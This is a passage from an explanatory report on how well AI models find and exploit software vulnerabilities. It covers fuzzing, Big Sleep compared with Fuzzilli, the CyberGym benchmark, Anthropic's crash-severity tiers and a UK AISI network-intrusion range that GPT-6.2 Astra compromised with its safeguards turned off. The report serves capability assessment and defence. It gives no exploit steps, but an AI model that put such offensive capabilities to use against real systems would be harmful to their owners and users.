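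Google also found that half of the vulnerabilities it thought AI had discovered would let an attacker run code remotely on a victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. The vulnerabilities attributed to AI were more serious on average than the two low-severity bugs that Chang's team highlighted. The difference probably has more to do with how people use the tools than with AI, since researchers tend to direct their agents at important systems.

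An AI agent from the company Hacktron found one of these vulnerabilities in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and customers needed to update. Markovic reports that one group was exploiting the flaw within four days of the public announcement, and five more were within a week. The attackers stole data and installed malware. An organisation on a 30-day patch cycle would have been exposed for most of a month after the first attacks. Google called such cases an early indicator, not an established trend.

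### Bugs that attackers keep secret

A low exploitation rate among disclosed bugs doesn't measure how many bugs attackers have found for themselves. VulnCheck's 1,061 vulnerabilities are ones that somebody reported and credited to AI. A bug that an attacker finds with AI and keeps secret is missing from both the 1,061 and the 14 that were exploited. If attackers were secretly exploiting another 50 such bugs, the rate would still be 1.3%.

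The rate measures what attackers do with bugs defenders have already found, often after a fix is available. It is useful for judging whether disclosure does more harm than good. But the argument about attackers having the same tools is mainly about bugs that attackers find first.

Counts of zero-days are a closer measure, but they include only attacks that somebody noticed. In its review of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledged that its figures may not reflect all zero-day exploitation. The totals also depend heavily on who is counting. VulnCheck listed 495 exploited vulnerabilities in six months, while Google listed 141 in eight months. Even when investigators discover a zero-day, they may be unable to tell whether the attackers used AI to find it.

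Defenders can make attackers' secret bugs useless by finding and fixing the same ones, even without knowing that attackers have them. Running OSS-Fuzz-Gen widely should do this for bugs that attackers found with similar fuzz targets. It would do little about logic errors like the one in May. Google recognised AI's part in that case from traces left in the code, which a more careful attacker could easily remove.

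## What do the results tell people who assess dangerous AI capabilities?

Records of past attacks leave out the ones nobody noticed, so people who assess dangerous AI capabilities also test models directly. A full assessment of cyber risk has to cover what a model can do, how much that adds to the tools attackers already have, who can get access to the model, and how defenders will respond. Chang's team measured only what a model could do on one task.

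Restricting access to a model limits who can misuse it without making it less capable. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected companies and open-source developers.

### From a fuzz target to a compromised network

Before an attacker can use a fuzzer's results to break into a system, someone has to write a fuzz target, run the fuzzer until something crashes, and confirm that a real flaw caused the crash. The attacker then needs a working exploit and a victim who runs the vulnerable software. A successful break-in may reach only one unimportant machine, so the attacker usually has to move from there to the rest of the network.

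The 2024 result covers writing the fuzz target, finding the flaw and part of the triage. It can't show whether a model could build an exploit or break into a network.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review supported by more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that AI can help attackers at several stages of an attack. According to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, it found particularly strong evidence that AI can help discover vulnerabilities. The fuzzing result therefore adds to the evidence on a capability that was already well documented.

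Progress at one stage of an attack may not lead to many more attacks. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* gives the example of attackers who hold back because they fear retaliation, and who would gain little from being able to do more. A lack of skills can also limit attacks. If a criminal group can build only one exploit a month, finding ten times as many bugs gives it a better choice of bugs, but it can still build only one exploit a month.

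### How much credit belongs to the model?

A language model, a fuzzer and its supporting software together found the 26 vulnerabilities. An assessor wants to know how the result would change with a better model. Measuring that would require a comparison that changes only the model, and the team published none.

The model does more of the work in Big Sleep, which grew out of Project Naptime, a Google project to evaluate how well language models could do offensive security research. In late 2024, Big Sleep found an exploitable flaw in SQLite that Google's researchers could not rediscover with conventional fuzzing, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*.

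Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, has since compared Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that Google built specifically for JavaScript engines. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) examines bugs that the two reported from April to September 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli runs continuously, while Big Sleep reviews new code once a day and writes a test case for each bug it finds.

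The winner depends on what one counts:

| V8 reports, April–September 2026 | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 45 | 37 |

Groß considered a vulnerability actionable if developers had made at least one fix for it and had not marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour. Counting only actionable vulnerabilities is the fairest of the three methods, and it turned Fuzzilli's lead into a small one for Big Sleep, partly because it left out duplicates that the reporting system had missed.

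The two systems often found different bugs. Only 25% of the specific bugs they reported overlapped, though this way of measuring overlap tends to miss matches. In dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, Groß estimated that roughly 60% overlapped. Even by that higher estimate, many vulnerabilities could be found by only one system, and Groß recommends that companies use both. Groß could not make a useful cost comparison, because Google had put more work into making the fuzzing system efficient and had tuned neither system for cost per bug.

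Big Sleep's result comes from only one program, V8, but it is more impressive because Google had already fuzzed V8 heavily and the easy bugs should have been gone. In 2024, Chang's team needed a fuzzer to find the flaws after the model had written the target. Now a system built around a model can read code, identify a possible bug and confirm it about as productively as a specialised fuzzer. The 2024 experiment did not test that ability, so anyone who used it to judge current models would probably underestimate them.

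### What a bug count measures

Even for an agentic bug finder, the number of bugs it finds depends heavily on where it looks and how much someone spends running it. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tracked serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The number rose to 142% above its 2025 baseline in April, when Mythos Preview appeared, and to 262% above it in May. Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from the extra spending.

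The maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners on it. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability and produced four false positives.

The lead developer of radare2, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs, received 372 reports from Anthropic's free scanning service in the autumn of 2026. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes checking them and finding no false positives, even though the project had used fuzzing and had already fixed the bugs found through an OpenAI programme. One person maintains radare2 as a hobby, and its policy is to fix known vulnerabilities within 24 hours. An assessor who looked only at curl would form a very different view of the technology from one who looked only at radare2.

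Different models also find different issues. The security company Echo ran three models on the same three open-source projects with the same instructions and checks. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that they found 121 distinct potential issues, of which 100 were found by only one model and just one by all three. A low count from one model is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe. The small overlap is also a reason to doubt that defenders will find the same bugs as attackers simply because both use AI, at least if they use different models.

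### OSS-Fuzz bugs as a test for models

OSS-Fuzz keeps a record of thousands of real bugs, with the input that triggers each one and the fix. Researchers have turned these bugs into tests for AI, a use that the project's founders probably didn't plan.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built the *CyberGym* benchmark from 1,507 past OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities in 188 projects. In the main task, a model receives the unfixed code and a short description of the vulnerability. It has to write an input that crashes this code but not the fixed version. A computer can check the answer using sanitizers, which are code added to a program to make it crash when it misuses memory.

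Reproducing a vulnerability from a description is easier than finding an unknown bug, because the description usually gives the rough location and cause. The benchmark has four levels. At the lowest, the model gets only the code. At the highest, it also gets the fix, which simulates the situation of an attacker who studies a public patch while other people are still installing it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the vulnerabilities at the lowest level.

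Scores on the main task have risen quickly. In the 2025 tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks when it could reason at length. Anthropic reported 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, later raised to 74%, and 83% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models. About 5% of its descriptions are too vague to identify the right bug. The instructions also don't make clear that the model must trigger that bug and no other. If any crash counts, the best models succeed more than 95% of the time, so they probably fail some tasks because they trigger a different bug.

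Wang and colleagues also let models look for new bugs in 431 OSS-Fuzz projects. GPT-5 found 22 zero-days and GPT-4.1 found seven, with four in common. GPT-5 had also done better on the benchmark, which suggests that scores on old bugs give some indication of how well a model finds new ones.

CyberGym covers only memory errors that sanitizers can detect, mostly in C and C++. It leaves out logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of searching for these with language models and found that the simplest worked best. A model could become very good at finding logic bugs, as criminals' models may already be, without scoring any higher on CyberGym.

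### Has the model seen the answer before?

OSS-Fuzz bugs and their fixes eventually become public, so a model may have read about them during training. Wang and colleagues tested for this by comparing each model's success rate on bugs published before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the older bugs and 12.5% of the newer ones, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning solved 7.7% and 8.0%. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the older bugs and 5.6% of the newer ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

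This is reassuring about those models, but the newer groups were small. GPT-4.1 solved only eight of its 142 newer bugs, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Also, the most recent bug in CyberGym dates from April 2025, so a model trained on later data may have seen all 1,507 bugs, leaving no newer group to compare. The follow-up benchmark *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) can build its tasks directly from OSS-Fuzz's records, which makes it easier to add recent bugs.

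Remembering training data does sometimes help a model. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the model, when asked to exploit known flaws in Linux, referred in a few cases to published explanations of how to do it. This was one reason they shifted to zero-days, which can't have been in the training data. But nobody knows how many zero-days a program contains, so a test based on them has no maximum score, and its results again depend on the budget and the choice of program.

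### Anthropic's test on OSS-Fuzz projects

Anthropic also runs its models on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz and grades the worst crash each model can cause on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control of what the program does next (tier 5). The scale therefore starts with the sort of result Chang's team reported and extends well into exploit development.

Carlini and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts input:

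| Severity | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 150–175 | 595 for tiers 1 and 2 together |
| Tier 2 | about 100 | (included above) |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1, at tier 3 | a handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused at least twice as many minor crashes as the older models, but the bigger change was in the most severe results. Mythos Preview took over ten programs, and the older models took over none. All ten programs had the latest fixes installed, so memorised old bugs would not have worked on them. Assessors who counted only crashes would have seen a large improvement but missed the takeovers, which are more dangerous.

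Ten out of 7,000 is still a low success rate, but it comes from a single attempt at each entry point, and an attacker could try many times.

In June, Epoch AI reported newer figures from Anthropic's test. Claude Mythos 5 caused a crash 80% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 61.5%. These figures can't be compared with those from April, when Mythos Preview crashed fewer than one in ten entry points. Anthropic must have changed the targets, the number of attempts or the way it calculated the score. Outsiders can't rerun the test because Anthropic has not released it. Anthropic was still using the test for Claude Mythos 5.1, which did substantially better than Claude Opus 5.

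Another experiment shows the same gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. Anthropic gave models 41 known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine. Every model could trigger the flaws, but no model before Claude Opus 4.6 made progress towards breaking out of the engine's sandbox. Only Mythos Preview could do so reliably.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen public and private cyber benchmarks, which mostly test exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding bugs. Meserole (2026), who heads the Frontier Model Forum, a body funded by the AI industry, told the US Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that recent progress was in line with long-term trends. His evidence was mainly about general coding and finding bugs, so he and Epoch AI could both be right. If so, assessors who followed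 only the bug-finding trend that includes Chang's results would have had little warning of the jump in exploit development.

### Who assessors think will benefit

The International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, before Mythos Preview. It left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI.

The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (June 2026) predicts that attackers will gain more than defenders in the near term. AI can compress much of an attacker's work, such as finding vulnerabilities and deceiving people, into fewer steps. Defenders' work is harder to speed up because they have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install fixes without breaking anything.

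Defenders also look for vulnerabilities, so AI speeds up that step for both sides. The argument depends on the steps that follow, where Chang's team still needed people to review crashes and maintainers to fix the bugs.

The National Academies think defenders could eventually gain the advantage, because they can see their own systems and could use AI to check and repair them continuously. They say this depends on investment and better incentives. Galvin (2026), in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, quotes Paul England, a co-author, who calls the long-term outlook "cautiously optimistic". The National Academies also expect restrictions on the best models to help only temporarily, as similar abilities spread to models that anyone can download.

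Carlini and colleagues reach much the same view and, like Cappos and Johnson, use OSS-Fuzz as their precedent. They expect that, after a difficult transition, language models will help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic sells these models, so it has a reason to favour this view, but it also warned that careless releases could give attackers the advantage in the short term.

None of these forecasts is based on an agreed measurement. The National Academies found no widely accepted way to evaluate AI's cyber abilities or track how they change. Their near-term conclusion is based on expert judgement, and the fuzzing results could not have confirmed or refuted it.

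### Testing a whole attack

By the end of 2026, assessors were testing whether models could break into entire networks. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, which simulates a company network. It had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier range, which Mythos Preview was the first to complete in April, and unlike the earlier one, it had no weakness planted as a way in.

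GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in all 12 of its attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives Astra's fastest time as 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated computing cost of $50.

The AI Security Institute sees rapid progress in AI's cyber abilities since April. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. Critical is a capability threshold, a level of ability that a developer sets in advance and that triggers a requirement for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework reserved Critical for models that could, without human help, develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems. Writing fuzz targets would fall far short of that threshold, however many bugs the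 fuzzer then found.

The test measured the models' ability under favourable conditions. The institute had turned off their cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9 also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An attacker on a real network might set off an alarm and lose access halfway through. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

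A harder range with active defenders would answer part of the remaining question. Meserole also calls for uplift studies, which compare how well people do with and without a model's help. For fuzzing, such a study could give two groups of equally skilled people the same unfamiliar software and computing budget, give only one group a language model, and count the usable flaws each group finds.
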